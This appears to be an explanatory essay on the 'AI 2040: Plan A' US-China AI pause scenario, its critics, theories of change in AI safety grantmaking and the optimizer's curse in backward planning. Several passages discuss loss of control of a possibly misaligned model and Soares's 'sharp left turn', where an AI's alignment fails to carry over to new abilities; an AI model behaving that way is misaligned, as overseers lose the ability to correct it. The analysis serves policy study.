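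Alexander describes a limited handover in which human governments still make everyday policy, while AI controls the nuclear weapons and can refuse an order to launch them in a coup. The timeline is flexible. Rodriguez and Cox report that the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved, and Alexander says that superintelligence follows soon after the handover only for the sake of the story. In his view, if the trusted AI said it needed until 2100 to build superintelligence safely, people should wait.

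Before the handover, though, waiting is risky. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse, a secret project gets more time, and better chips and algorithms eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. So governments could extend the pause, but probably not by several decades.

### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040: Plan A* uses *scenario scrutiny*, which means testing a policy by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it works. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends asking throughout what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, with everyone already doing whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing.

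"AI 2040: Plan A" discusses making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In its example, an American company has a powerful model that may be misaligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The company may lose control of the model if it keeps using it, but it loses its lead if it stops. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, so the policy may prevent smaller harms but does little about loss of control, which is Plan A's main concern.

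The method also changed Plan A. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing this part, they realised that the countries would have trouble checking each other's compliance because much of the necessary equipment didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, called "Operation Warp Speed for Verification". They also changed their recommendations for what people should work on now. A planner working backward from the pause should also have found that the equipment was needed, but writing the scene made this hard to miss.

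*AI 2040: Plan A* treats it as a bad sign if nobody can write a plausible story in which a policy works, but it doesn't treat a plausible story as enough to justify the policy. It compares such a story to the blueprint a builder must submit with a bid, which helps the client reject bad bids but doesn't entitle the builder to the contract.

They also concede four drawbacks. Readers may argue over details that don't matter, since a story doesn't show which events its authors are confident about. A story also takes longer to read than a list of principles. Being specific may make writers more confident even though they are still confused about whatever they glossed over. And writers may become attached to one future and choose policies that work only there. AI Futures Project tries to reduce the last risk by writing several scenarios with different starting conditions.

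The method is supposed to expose actors who ignore their incentives for no apparent reason, but AI 2040 doesn't apply this test to the American government. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". This assumption is explicit and reasonable for some purposes, such as exploring whether China would accept a deal and whether cheating would be worthwhile. But it leaves untested whether a president would propose the deal or could carry it out. Testing that would require another version of the scenario in which Congress, the courts and the AI companies also pursue their own interests.

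### The authors' odds

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. Friedman reports that, at the launch, individual authors put the chance at 3% to 15%. They also estimated a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. In August, Rodriguez and Cox gave the authors' range as 5% to 20% for "Plan A (or something like it)".

The higher range may partly reflect the looser wording. But Lawfare says that Kokotajlo had changed his estimate by August. He told the interviewer he was encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 AI company employees said the government should be able to slow AI development.

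A deal made in 2029 has to last about eleven years to reach the handover. If it has a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good condition, then the launch estimates imply a chance of between

$$0.03 \times 0.52 \approx 0.02 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.15 \times 0.52 \approx 0.08$$

that governments will make the deal and keep it in good condition for ten years.

Kokotajlo also cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan. This looks low beside the 48%. Even if every catastrophe followed a failed deal, only

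$$0.15 / 0.48 \approx 31\%$$

of failed deals would end in one. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. If both estimates are right, the world would be considerably safer after a failed deal than it is now. This is possible, since some impaired deals might still work fairly well, and researchers might have made progress before the others collapsed. (The two numbers may also come from different people.) But it's an important assumption, and some of the plan's critics expect the opposite.

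A small chance of adoption doesn't make the recommendation a bad one. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, says that a partial or badly executed version would still help, because verification and very strong transparency achieve much of the benefit. Larsen has since said that the plan could work with less transparency. The authors therefore seem to regard verification as closer to a necessary milestone than full transparency is.

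### Would the two governments agree?

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. The United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should lead afterwards. The deal attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Even if inspectors could verify that a country was keeping its promises, the country would still need a reason to continue.

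Friedman also thinks Plan A treats the American government as if one person ran it. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and the Senate must consent to treaties. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could withdraw, and treat Plan A as a distant possibility.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project's reply to another critic, says that China would agree mainly because the present situation is terrible for it. AI Futures Project expects Chinese leaders to realise this as AI improves and America stays ahead. Friedman thinks those leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

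The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will necessarily stay behind. The blogger estimates that America leads by about eight months in AI models, while China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign the deal if it caught up, but says that America would then have more. He's probably right about each country, but both must want the deal at the same time.

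Mowshowitz replies to such doubts that politics can change quickly. In January 2020, few people would have predicted the unemployment benefits that the American government paid a few months later during the pandemic. This is a good reason not to dismiss the deal as impossible, but it's weaker evidence that the deal will happen, because frightened governments could also decide to race harder.

Richard Ngo, the consultant who complained that readers can't tell the scenario's forecasts from its recommendations, also thinks "Plan A" focuses too much on rivalry between countries. He expects AI to disrupt politics within the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats would fear each other's use of AI, and Chinese leaders would fear unrest. These fears might make governments cautious even without a treaty. Ngo thinks an international deal would be sturdier if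 it built on domestic regulation, and warns that leaders could use a deal imposed from above to consolidate power at home.

Kokotajlo has moved towards this view. He told Lawfare that he may regret having nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal, and he now thinks serious domestic regulation would make an agreement with China easier to reach. Such regulation would give the backcast an earlier milestone, and it would be useful even if China never signed.

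Ngo also thinks the handover is much too abrupt. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over power in 2040, before most of them could understand the change or consent to it. Mowshowitz says the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Their timetable presumably reflects how long they think the deal can last.

### Disputes and surveillance

1a3orn mainly objects that Plan A explains how countries would watch and punish each other, but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, countries ban a training method if a majority of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. But countries usually sign agreements to replace that kind of bargaining with rules. Governments would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come before the rival starts destroying data centres.

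It would also be hard to know when to carry out the threat. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a training run was dangerous. Each government might suspect that the other would use the threat for some unrelated purpose.

Kokotajlo answers that the authors debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better idea. He thinks even the loose arrangement they chose would improve significantly on the present. That may be true, but governments would have to negotiate the missing rules before relying on them, so a full backcast needs a milestone for that negotiation.

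The blogger also worries about privacy. Inspection equipment could make it easy for a government to read what people ask AI, and by the 2030s most work and politics might pass through AI. Plan A includes an elaborate way to punish a country that trains dangerous AI, but nothing comparable for one that spies on its citizens. Kokotajlo replies that surveillance would probably be worse under most other plans, which would have fewer companies offering AI and less public oversight. He adds that Plan A could allow much more private use than the scenario does.

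### If the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson agrees that the world will have to slow AI down at some point. But in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he argues that a failed deal could leave the world in more danger than no deal. During the slowdown, countries keep building chips. By 2033 they have about 100 times as much compute as in 2030, and by 2040 about 100 times more again. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. So if the deal broke down, the explosion would run faster by a factor of

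$$5^2 = 25 \text{ in 2033} \quad \text{and} \quad 5^4 = 625 \text{ in 2040}.$$

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that more chips can't speed up some work, such as an experiment that takes a week to run. Fourteen hours is therefore probably much too short, but a few weeks could still be too little time for governments to notice what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out.

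AI 2040: Plan A acknowledges this problem, and its main answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking, but here the same fear would discourage the response that the plan needs. If America cheated, China could either destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave them alone and join the race. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy.

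This is Plan A's own question about incentives, applied to the moment when a good answer matters most to the plan. China has a strong reason to strike if its leaders believe the intelligence explosion will probably kill everyone. If they are unsure, they may hesitate for several days, which Davidson thinks could be too long.

He considers programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. But people would then be trusting AI with a decision about war, perhaps years before they had solved alignment.

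Davidson also suggests limiting chips at first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would be very reluctant to destroy valuable chips they already had. The drawbacks are that software leaks more easily to secret projects and the resulting AI might reason in ways people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with software. He also worries that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal failed.

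### Planning or muddling through

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes criticism from Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. He objects to having one big plan and prefers the trial and error that societies usually use to deal with new technology, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases. He also thinks the plan would give governments tools for repression, and doubts that economies could grow by 50% in 2032.

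The authors reply that they don't propose a central planner. Under their plan, private companies would work on alignment, regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous practices, and ten extra years would leave more room for trial and error. They accept that they should have separated description from recommendation more clearly, and admit that they don't much like their proposal to tax AI persuasion. They also accuse Krier of misrepresenting them, but some commenters think several of the supposed misrepresentations are ordinary disagreements.

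How much trial and error can achieve depends on whether people would survive the errors. One of the authors suggests in the same discussion that Krier doesn't expect AI to become vastly more capable than people, and that most of their other disagreements follow from this. Vitalik Buterin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says he would side with the critics if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to the authors if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. Since he is confident of neither, he suggests agreeing in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement, because people have already ignored several supposed red lines.

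### Plan S, a long halt

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to Plan S, the indefinite halt, but argues that the agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. Countries that cooperate under Plan A get better AI and rapid growth, much of which they would have to give up for a long time under Plan S.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan S has a better chance of working than Plan A. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he expects people who use AI to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and go ahead anyway. He hopes Plan A would produce evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

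The case for Plan S depends heavily on how long an agreement can last. If it had the same 52% chance of surviving each decade as the Plan A deal, its chance of surviving 25 years would be

$$0.52^{2.5} \approx 0.19.$$

A simpler ban might last longer, since countries would have fewer decisions to argue about, or it might fail sooner because they would get less in return.

One proposed version would also dismantle the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would have to rebuild the industry before they could race at full speed. This would avoid much of the danger Davidson sees in Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks this version might be at least as good as Plan A, but worries about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but could be decisive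 in a world that had given up its chips.

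## Theories of change in philanthropy and AI safety grantmaking

A *theory of change* is a stated causal chain from an organisation's activities to its long-term goal, with the assumptions at each link. A charity cannot negotiate a treaty between the United States and China, for example, but it can pay engineers to build the equipment that inspectors would need. Before paying them, it will want to set out how their work is supposed to help bring about the treaty.

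People usually draw up a theory of change much as they would a backcast, starting from the goal and working back to what they should do. But a backcast of the 2034 limit on training runs has to include everything that must happen, whoever does it. The engineers' theory of change is about their own contribution, so they can treat the negotiations as an assumption. A theory of change also doesn't need to describe a full end state. A charity that trains unemployed teenagers can aim to get them into steady jobs without describing the city's economy in 2050.

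### From backward mapping to the Aspen Institute

An early relative of the method came from research on why public programmes go wrong. Elmore (1979), in *Backward mapping*, complained that even the most influential studies gave "desultory and strategically vague" advice. Elmore proposed starting at the bottom, with the behaviour a policy is meant to change, and then asking what each level of government could do about it and what it would need. Policymakers usually planned from the top down, with a legislature stating an aim, a ministry writing rules, and local offices expected to follow them.

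If teenagers can't find work, for example, the planner might start with an employer deciding whether to hire one. The planner would then ask what a training centre could do to affect that decision, and only after that what the ministry should pay for. Elmore worked back through the organisations that would carry out the policy, rather than through time as backcasters do.

The sociologist Carol Weiss helped create the field of programme evaluation. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 essay for the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, she argued that every social programme depends on a theory about why it will work, even if nobody has written it down. She said evaluators should write the theory down in as much detail as possible and then check which parts hold. The essay became a classic, according to Rallis, a former student of hers.

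Weiss's main example is a programme that teaches disadvantaged young people job skills and work habits. She lists fifteen things that have to happen for it to work. Among other things, the young people have to hear about the training, sign up, attend regularly and learn what the trainers teach. Then there have to be jobs with adequate pay, employers have to hire the trainees, and the trainees have to stay. The programme also assumes that young people are out of work mainly because they lack skills and good habits. If the main reason is instead a shortage of jobs, the programme could achieve very little even if the trainers do everything well.

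Weiss was not surprised that even the best programmes raised employment by only 5 to 10 percent, since they could fail at so many points. For a celebrated programme in San Diego, about 6 percent more participants than non-participants were employed after two years, and some of that difference later faded.

The Aspen Institute published further guides, and the idea became a way to plan programmes as well as evaluate them. The usual procedure is:

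1. State the long-term outcome, such as "trainees are in steady work two years later".
2. Work back to its preconditions, the earlier outcomes that have to come first. Trainees need marketable skills, and employers need to be willing to hire them.
3. Choose interventions, the things the organisation will do to bring about those preconditions.
4. Choose an indicator for each outcome, so that somebody can tell whether it has happened.
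5. State the assumption behind every link, such as "local employers will have vacancies".

Weiss thought program staff would benefit from doing this together because they often have different theories without realising it. She imagined a preschool teacher who believes in unconditional affection, working for a supervisor who wants children to learn their numbers and colours before they get any approval. The two might cancel out each other's efforts.

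In later work, Weiss distinguished *implementation theory*, which covers whether people carry out the planned activities, from *programme theory*, which covers how those activities are supposed to have an effect. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* describes a programme that staff run correctly and that gets good results, but through a different mechanism than its designers expected. The distinction matters to funders because most progress reports are about implementation. A grantee can truthfully report that it held every class it promised without learning whether employers care about the classes.

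### What AI safety funders ask for

Funders of AI safety work often ask for much less than this. Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors can share the work of evaluating projects and split the cost of funding them, tries to make applying quick. Its *Apply for funding* lists four required sections: what the applicants are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and logistical details. Applicants can structure the first three however they want. They may well explain how their work leads to a safer world, but no section requires it.

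Evaluators then recommend grants, and can recommend organisations that never applied. Donors can see records of evaluators' recommendations before deciding whose judgment to trust. The platform pays evaluators 2% of the money donors allocate through them.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also started with a short form when it invited proposals on biosecurity in 2026, including work on how AI affects biological risks. The announcement, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*, asked for an expression of interest of no more than 500 words. That is enough space to state a goal and a few steps toward it, but not to defend the assumptions behind each step. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* criticizes another funder, Longview, for having no application process.

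When applicants don't have to supply a theory of change, someone else has to work one out. Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to entrepreneurs, explained why it granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition. Researchers can get different scores when they test the same AI model on the same benchmark, because nobody records the testing conditions. The coalition built a standard format for recording scores, and the grant pays for a public dashboard where policymakers and researchers can compare the results.

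This chain is short and clear, and there is evidence for part of it. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has adopted the format, so at least one important organisation finds it useful. The last link is harder to check, because the dashboard will help governments deal with dangerous AI only if officials make different decisions after reading it.

In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander mentions recommending grants to organisations working on technology that would let countries monitor each other's data centres, a later step towards an international agreement. He doesn't name the organisations or give the amounts. He was also helping to evaluate applications to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with the billionaire Jaan Tallinn, but doesn't say whether these grants were part of that round. In its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026),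 the fund said it expected six recommenders to review applications for its main track and $10 million to $20 million to be distributed.

### A grant for checking equipment

Suppose a funder is considering a grant of $600,000 over 18 months for a team that wants to build a checking device of this kind. The device would record the calculations that chips perform in a data centre, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat a random sample of them and compare the answers. The details are invented, but *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that researchers discussed repeating calculations as one approach at a workshop in May 2026.

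| Link | Assumption | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The team builds a prototype | It can get chips like those in large data centres | The prototype works by month 6 |
| 2. The prototype catches hidden training runs | It records everything the chips do | Outside attackers fail to hide a run in month 9 |
| 3. A data-centre operator tries it | It protects customers' secrets and barely slows their work | An operator agrees to a trial by month 15 |
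| 4. Rival governments trust it | Their own engineers can check that it isn't a spying device | Both governments send engineers to examine it by month 18 |
| 5. The governments agree to a limit and keep it (*weakest link*) | They want a limit and lack only a way to check it | None during the grant |

The second link depends on some simple mathematics. If a cheating country disguises a fraction \(f\) of the recorded calculations, and inspectors repeat \(n\) of them at random, the chance that they miss every disguised one is

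$$(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the calculations are disguised and the inspectors repeat 300, the chance that they miss every disguised one is \(0.99^{300} \approx 0.05\), so they would catch the country 95% of the time. But this works only for calculations that the device records. If a country can use the chips without leaving a record, repeating more calculations won't help.

So before the work begins, the funder could agree on a condition for ending the grant. In month 9, outside attackers who know how the device works would try to run some training without leaving a record. If they succeeded, the team would get three months to fix the problem. If the attackers then succeeded again, the funder would end the grant in month 12 and, assuming steady spending, save $200,000.

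A failure would be evidence against this design but not against verification in general. The May workshop also covered physical sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The funder might put the remaining money into one of these approaches.

Some assumptions matter much more than others. In AI 2040, the countries soon become confident that they can prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and they resume building more capable AI in January 2030. Larsen says the plan doesn't depend on that date, since the countries could stay paused for longer, but it does depend somewhat on experts eventually agreeing about whether theft is possible. Similarly, the team could finish its prototype in month 8 without much harm, but a device that misses some of the calculations isn't worth installing.

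The fifth link is the weakest, and nothing the engineers do in 18 months would reveal much about it. Even AI 2040 doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A. The team could meet every target while the two governments became less interested in a deal. The funder therefore has to judge the fifth link before making the grant, using political evidence that the engineers can't supply.

A funder using a theory of change also has to ask whether someone else would have paid. Lightcone Commons observes that charitable funders would each prefer others to pay first, because this leaves them more money for the things only they care about. If another funder was about to pay for the same device, every step in the theory of change could happen as planned and the grant would still have made no difference.

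### Do theories of change improve results?

The evidence is mostly about how people use theories of change. In 1995 Weiss warned against "grandiose promises", because evaluators had completed only a few large theory-based studies. Birckmayer and Weiss (2000), in *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, examined six published evaluations. The method had some benefits, such as identifying unnecessary parts of a programme, but the evaluators didn't always explain how their data related to the theory. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that using a programme's theory had become common but was often simplistic.

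Breuer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (2016), a systematic review of 62 papers. They found that most of the papers gave too little detail about how people had developed or used the theory, and they proposed a checklist for reporting such work.

None of this shows whether organisations with a theory of change achieve more than those without one. Comparing the two groups wouldn't settle it, because well-run organisations are probably more likely to write one and would do better anyway. A grant platform could run a fairer test by asking a randomly chosen half of its applicants for a causal chain with its assumptions. Some years later, judges who didn't know which half each project came from could rate its results.

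Weiss argued that tracking each step makes it more plausible that a programme caused its results. That seems right, but evaluators knew the size of San Diego's effect because they had compared participants with a control group. A treaty between two great powers has no control group, so funders of verification work have to rely more on tracking the steps.

### Tidy stories and exploratory research

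A common objection is that theories of change favour people who tell neat stories. The engineers in the example can describe a device, a test and a customer. A researcher working out what it would mean for an AI to accept correction can't honestly say which government will use the answer. If a funder insists on a complete chain from research to impact, this researcher will either lose the grant to the engineers or make up the missing steps.

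Grant applications make this worse. Weiss wanted staff to examine their assumptions together, and staff had every reason to be frank, but applicants are competing for money. Lightcone Commons says that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, and that there are few reliable signs of a good grant and even fewer that are hard to fake. An applicant who admits that the fifth link is weak may lose to one who hides it.

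Funders that don't ask for a theory of change can also neglect unclear work. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that Alexander's grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some because they were too hard to evaluate. The review of AI safety funders recommends that one funder add a category for "deconfusion", research that tries to clarify basic concepts.

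Defenders of the method can reply that exploratory researchers still have reasons for choosing one question over another and can state them. The researcher working on correction might write, "In six months I will have a definition that handles these three cases, or an explanation of why my approach can't." That gives the first link in the chain and an indicator for it, and a funder can pay for that work without pretending to know the later links. The reply works if funders accept short chains, but not if they score applications by how completely the chain reaches the final goal.

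Evidence of past work can also substitute for a story. Alexander's programme gave Markus Englund $50,000 for software that detects fabricated data. The programme doesn't always expect projects of this kind to succeed, but Englund's application stood out because he had already built the tool.

Max Harms, who manages a fund for research on *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, pays for some work after it is finished. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes prizes totaling $75,000 over two rounds, for about two dozen researchers. The judge can read the finished research, so nobody has to predict where it will lead. But the prizes average only about $3,000 per researcher, and they arrive after the researchers have had to cover their living expenses. Harms hopes to make the prizes larger and more predictable, so that people can plan around them.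 Until then, researchers without savings or a salary will still need funding in advance.

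## Motivated path-finding

*Motivated path-finding* means searching for a route to a fixed goal until one turns up, then treating that route as evidence that the goal is reachable. Grant applicants have an obvious reason to make their causal chains look complete. Planners doing a backcast may have a similar reason even when no money is at stake, because they usually want to reach the goal.

Suppose the planners working on the 2034 limit calculate that a treaty among many states would take until 2036. They try a deal between the states that own most of the chips, but one of those states won't admit inspectors. They try sensors outside the data centres, then a smaller group of states, then a weak limit that tightens later. Their twentieth pathway reaches the limit on 1 January 2034, but only if legislatures act within nine months and the equipment passes its attack tests the first time. The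 planners show this pathway to their minister as proof that the limit is achievable, without mentioning the other nineteen.

### The argument and its premises

The case against trusting these planners can be put in four premises:

1. They fix the goal before they know whether anyone can reach it.
2. They search until they find a path, and then they stop.
3. Some steps are so uncertain that the planners can adjust their estimates until the path works.
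4. They treat the finished path as evidence that the goal is reachable.

If all four are true, the planners will come to believe that the goal is reachable whether or not it is.

Backcasting starts from a fixed goal by definition, and this does little harm by itself. An engineer asked to bridge a particular river also starts from a fixed goal, and can still report that the ground won't support a bridge.

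Planners who use backcasting can deny that they search until they find a path. The participants at Lake Peipsi in Estonia, for example, looked for a way to meet their phosphorus target and reported that they hadn't found one. Planners who do find a path can also look for reasons it would fail.

Whether they can adjust the steps depends on what the steps are. The Danish planners in Zealand couldn't do much about the 129 petajoules of renewable energy available to the region, because other people can check a figure like that. Nobody can check the chance that a parliament will ratify a treaty in 2031. If a pathway has five milestones and the planners raise each one's chance from 80% to 90%, the chance that all five hold goes from 33% to 59%. Each change looks small and easy to defend, yet together they turn a probable failure into a probable success. (Critics suspect that climate modellers did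 something similar with negative emissions, the removal of carbon dioxide from the air.)

The easiest reply for careful backcasters is to deny that they treat the path as evidence. AI 2040 lays out a very detailed path and still gives governments only a small chance of taking it. But a finished path may be some evidence, and it would be odd to ignore it. How strong that evidence is depends on how many paths the planners tried and how accurately they judged them.

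### The best of twenty paths

Suppose the planners consider twenty paths, and each really has a 5% chance of success. The planners are honest and have no bias, but their estimates contain random errors. It's convenient to measure the errors in log-odds. If \(p\) is the chance of success, the log-odds are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about −2.94 for a 5% chance. Let the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. About two times in three, the planners will then judge a 5% path to have a chance somewhere between 2% and 13%, which is quite good for a political forecast.

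They recommend the path that looks best. The largest of twenty such errors is typically about 1.82, so the estimate for that path is typically

$$-2.94 + 1.82 = -1.12,$$

or about 25%. The planners report a one-in-four chance when the true chance is one in twenty, and nobody has been dishonest.

The exaggeration grows with the number of paths and with the size of the errors. This table gives the typical (median) estimate for the best-looking path when every path really has a 5% chance:

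| Paths considered | Errors half as large | Errors with standard deviation 1 | Errors twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 12% | 25% | 67% |
| 100 | 15% | 38% | 88% |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can affect any decision in which people estimate the value of several options and pick the highest. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment from picking that option is 0.85. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about twice the standard deviation, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

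Twenty equally bad paths are an unfavourable case. If one path is much better than the others, it will probably look best because it is best, and luck matters less. Disappointment therefore shrinks as the true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some wrong numbers in the original article but kept this result.

Their remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate back towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the true log-odds of such paths vary around a mean \(m\) with standard deviation \(\tau\), and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the corrected figure for an estimate \(e\) is

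$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1}(e - m).$$

When all the paths are equally good, \(\tau\) is zero and the correction takes the 25% back to 5%. When \(\tau\) is 1, it takes the 25% halfway back on the log-odds scale, to about 12%. To use the formula, planners need values for \(m\) and \(\tau\). They can't get these from the path they have just written, so they need to know the outcomes of similar plans.

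The model also shows how much the minister should learn from an announcement that the planners have found a path. Suppose the minister starts with a 10% belief that one of the twenty paths is good, meaning that it has a 40% chance of success, while the others have 5%. If there is no good path, all twenty have 5%. The planners will announce that they have found a path if any looks at least 20% likely to succeed. They will do this 95% of the time if there is a good path, but also 71% of the time if there isn't. The announcement should therefore raise the minister's belief that there is a good path only from 10% to about 13%.

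If the errors were half as large, the planners would announce success in only about 2% of the cases where every path was bad, and an announcement of success should raise the minister's belief from 10% to about 86%. The objection to path-finding is therefore much stronger against plans based on political guesses than against plans based on quantities engineers can measure.

### Explaining a path makes it more believable

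None of this arithmetic involves wishful thinking. Real planners also spend months imagining that their plan succeeds, which probably affects their judgment.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviewed experiments in which people became more confident that something was true after explaining why it might be true or imagining a scenario in which it happened. Koehler argued that people do such tasks by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is correct and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they frame the problem, how they interpret evidence and what information they look for. Their confidence in the hypothesis rises at the expense of alternatives that may be just as good.

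The effect seems reliable. Hirt and Markman describe it as one of the clearest demonstrations that merely thinking about a future event makes it seem more likely. In a later paper on explanation, Tešić and Hahn also call the finding consistent, and add that people more readily believe simple explanations.

Backcasting is almost exactly this kind of task, and the bestseller exercise at RAND's workshop on AI is the clearest example. AI Futures Project acknowledges the same danger in its own method, noting that writers may overestimate how likely their scenario is because they can imagine it more easily than scenarios they haven't written.

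### Experiments on planning backward

The experiments that compare backward with forward planning are more encouraging, at least for predicting completion dates. In four experiments, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016, *Backward planning*) randomly assigned people to plan a task from end to beginning, from beginning to end, or in any order they liked, and then asked them when they would finish.

In the first experiment, 232 students imagined getting ready for a date at 8 p.m. Those who planned backward expected to be ready 31 minutes early, compared with 43 minutes for those who planned forward. In the second, 136 students planned an imaginary essay with a reward for handing it in early. The backward planners expected to finish 2.3 days before the deadline, and the forward planners 3.4 days. In the third, 147 students planned real projects of their own, and the difference was similar.

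For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited 187 people online, each with a real project due within two weeks, and later asked what had happened. These are the averages for the 125 who reported finishing, in days before the deadline:

| Direction of planning | Predicted finish | Actual finish | Too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 2.82 | 2.64 | 0.18 |
| Forward | 3.91 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
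| Participant's choice | 3.00 | 1.79 | 1.21 |

Planning backward almost eliminated the optimism. It seems to have worked by changing people's predictions, since the differences in when they finished were too small to be statistically reliable. Backward planners also tended to list more steps and expect more obstacles, though neither effect appeared in all four experiments. Wiese and colleagues admit that backward planners may partly have been anchoring on the deadline, which they thought about first.

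This is good evidence that backward planning can make dates more realistic, but motivated path-finding is mainly about whether people will finish, not when. The comparison also leaves out what would be the most interesting cases in a study of path-finding, the 36 people who answered the follow-up without reporting that they had finished.

*Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit* (Park, Lu and Hedgcock, 2017) compared planning forward with planning backward from a goal, in five studies with about 300 students, according to KQED's *How reverse planning for goals can help students succeed in school*. *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests* (Iasevoli, 2018) describes two of them. In one, 53 American undergraduates put 15 study activities in order for a real exam, and in the other, 60 students at a Chinese business school did the same for an imaginary job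 interview. Those who worked backward said they would put in more effort. Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference* reports another study, in which backward planners got better marks in a final exam.

Backward planners were also more confident of reaching their goals and felt less short of time, but only when the goal was complicated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* offers one possible explanation, which is that people who start at the end have already assumed that they succeeded, while people who start from the present have to think about what might stop them. Wiese and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that backward planners expect more obstacles. Both could be right if backward planners notice more obstacles but assume they will overcome them.

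In a master's thesis, *Goal Distance as Boundary Condition for Backward Planning*, Ünlü (2024) had 104 people put 19 tasks in order for an imaginary company event. Planning backward made people more confident that the event would succeed, especially when it was six months away rather than one. But backward planners didn't find their plans any clearer than forward planners did, and they rated planning as more difficult (4.8 versus 3.4 on a seven-point scale). There was no sign that their plans were better, and because the event never took place, it's impossible to know whether they were too confident.

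### From exams to treaties

A student planning for an exam has passed exams before, works alone and knows the result within weeks, whereas the 2034 limit would be the first of its kind, would need several governments to cooperate and is seven years away. Wiese and colleagues didn't test planning in groups. They suggest that backward planning might help most with distant projects, because people usually imagine those in less detail, but the projects they studied were due within a month.

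Motivation also matters less in policy. If planning backward makes a student study harder, the student's extra confidence may be justified. A planner in a ministry may also work harder, but that does little to persuade a rival government to admit inspectors. The policy planner could therefore become more confident without becoming much more likely to succeed.

The experiments on explanation probably carry over better, because they test how people judge whether something is true, which planners also do. They still don't show how large the effect would be among professionals who spend a year on a plan and argue about it with colleagues. It might be smaller because colleagues object, or larger because the planners assume success for so long.

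### Plans that miss the hard part

A plan can also go wrong by being most detailed where the problem is easiest. Nate Soares of MIRI criticized alignment research for this in a July 2022 essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. The hard bit he meant is the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new kinds of task but its alignment doesn't. Methods that kept a weaker system well behaved would then probably stop working. Soares thought most research proposals didn't deal with this. In an earlier essay, *A central AI alignment problem*, he wrote that almost nobody was working on the technical challenges that looked most central and unavoidable to him.

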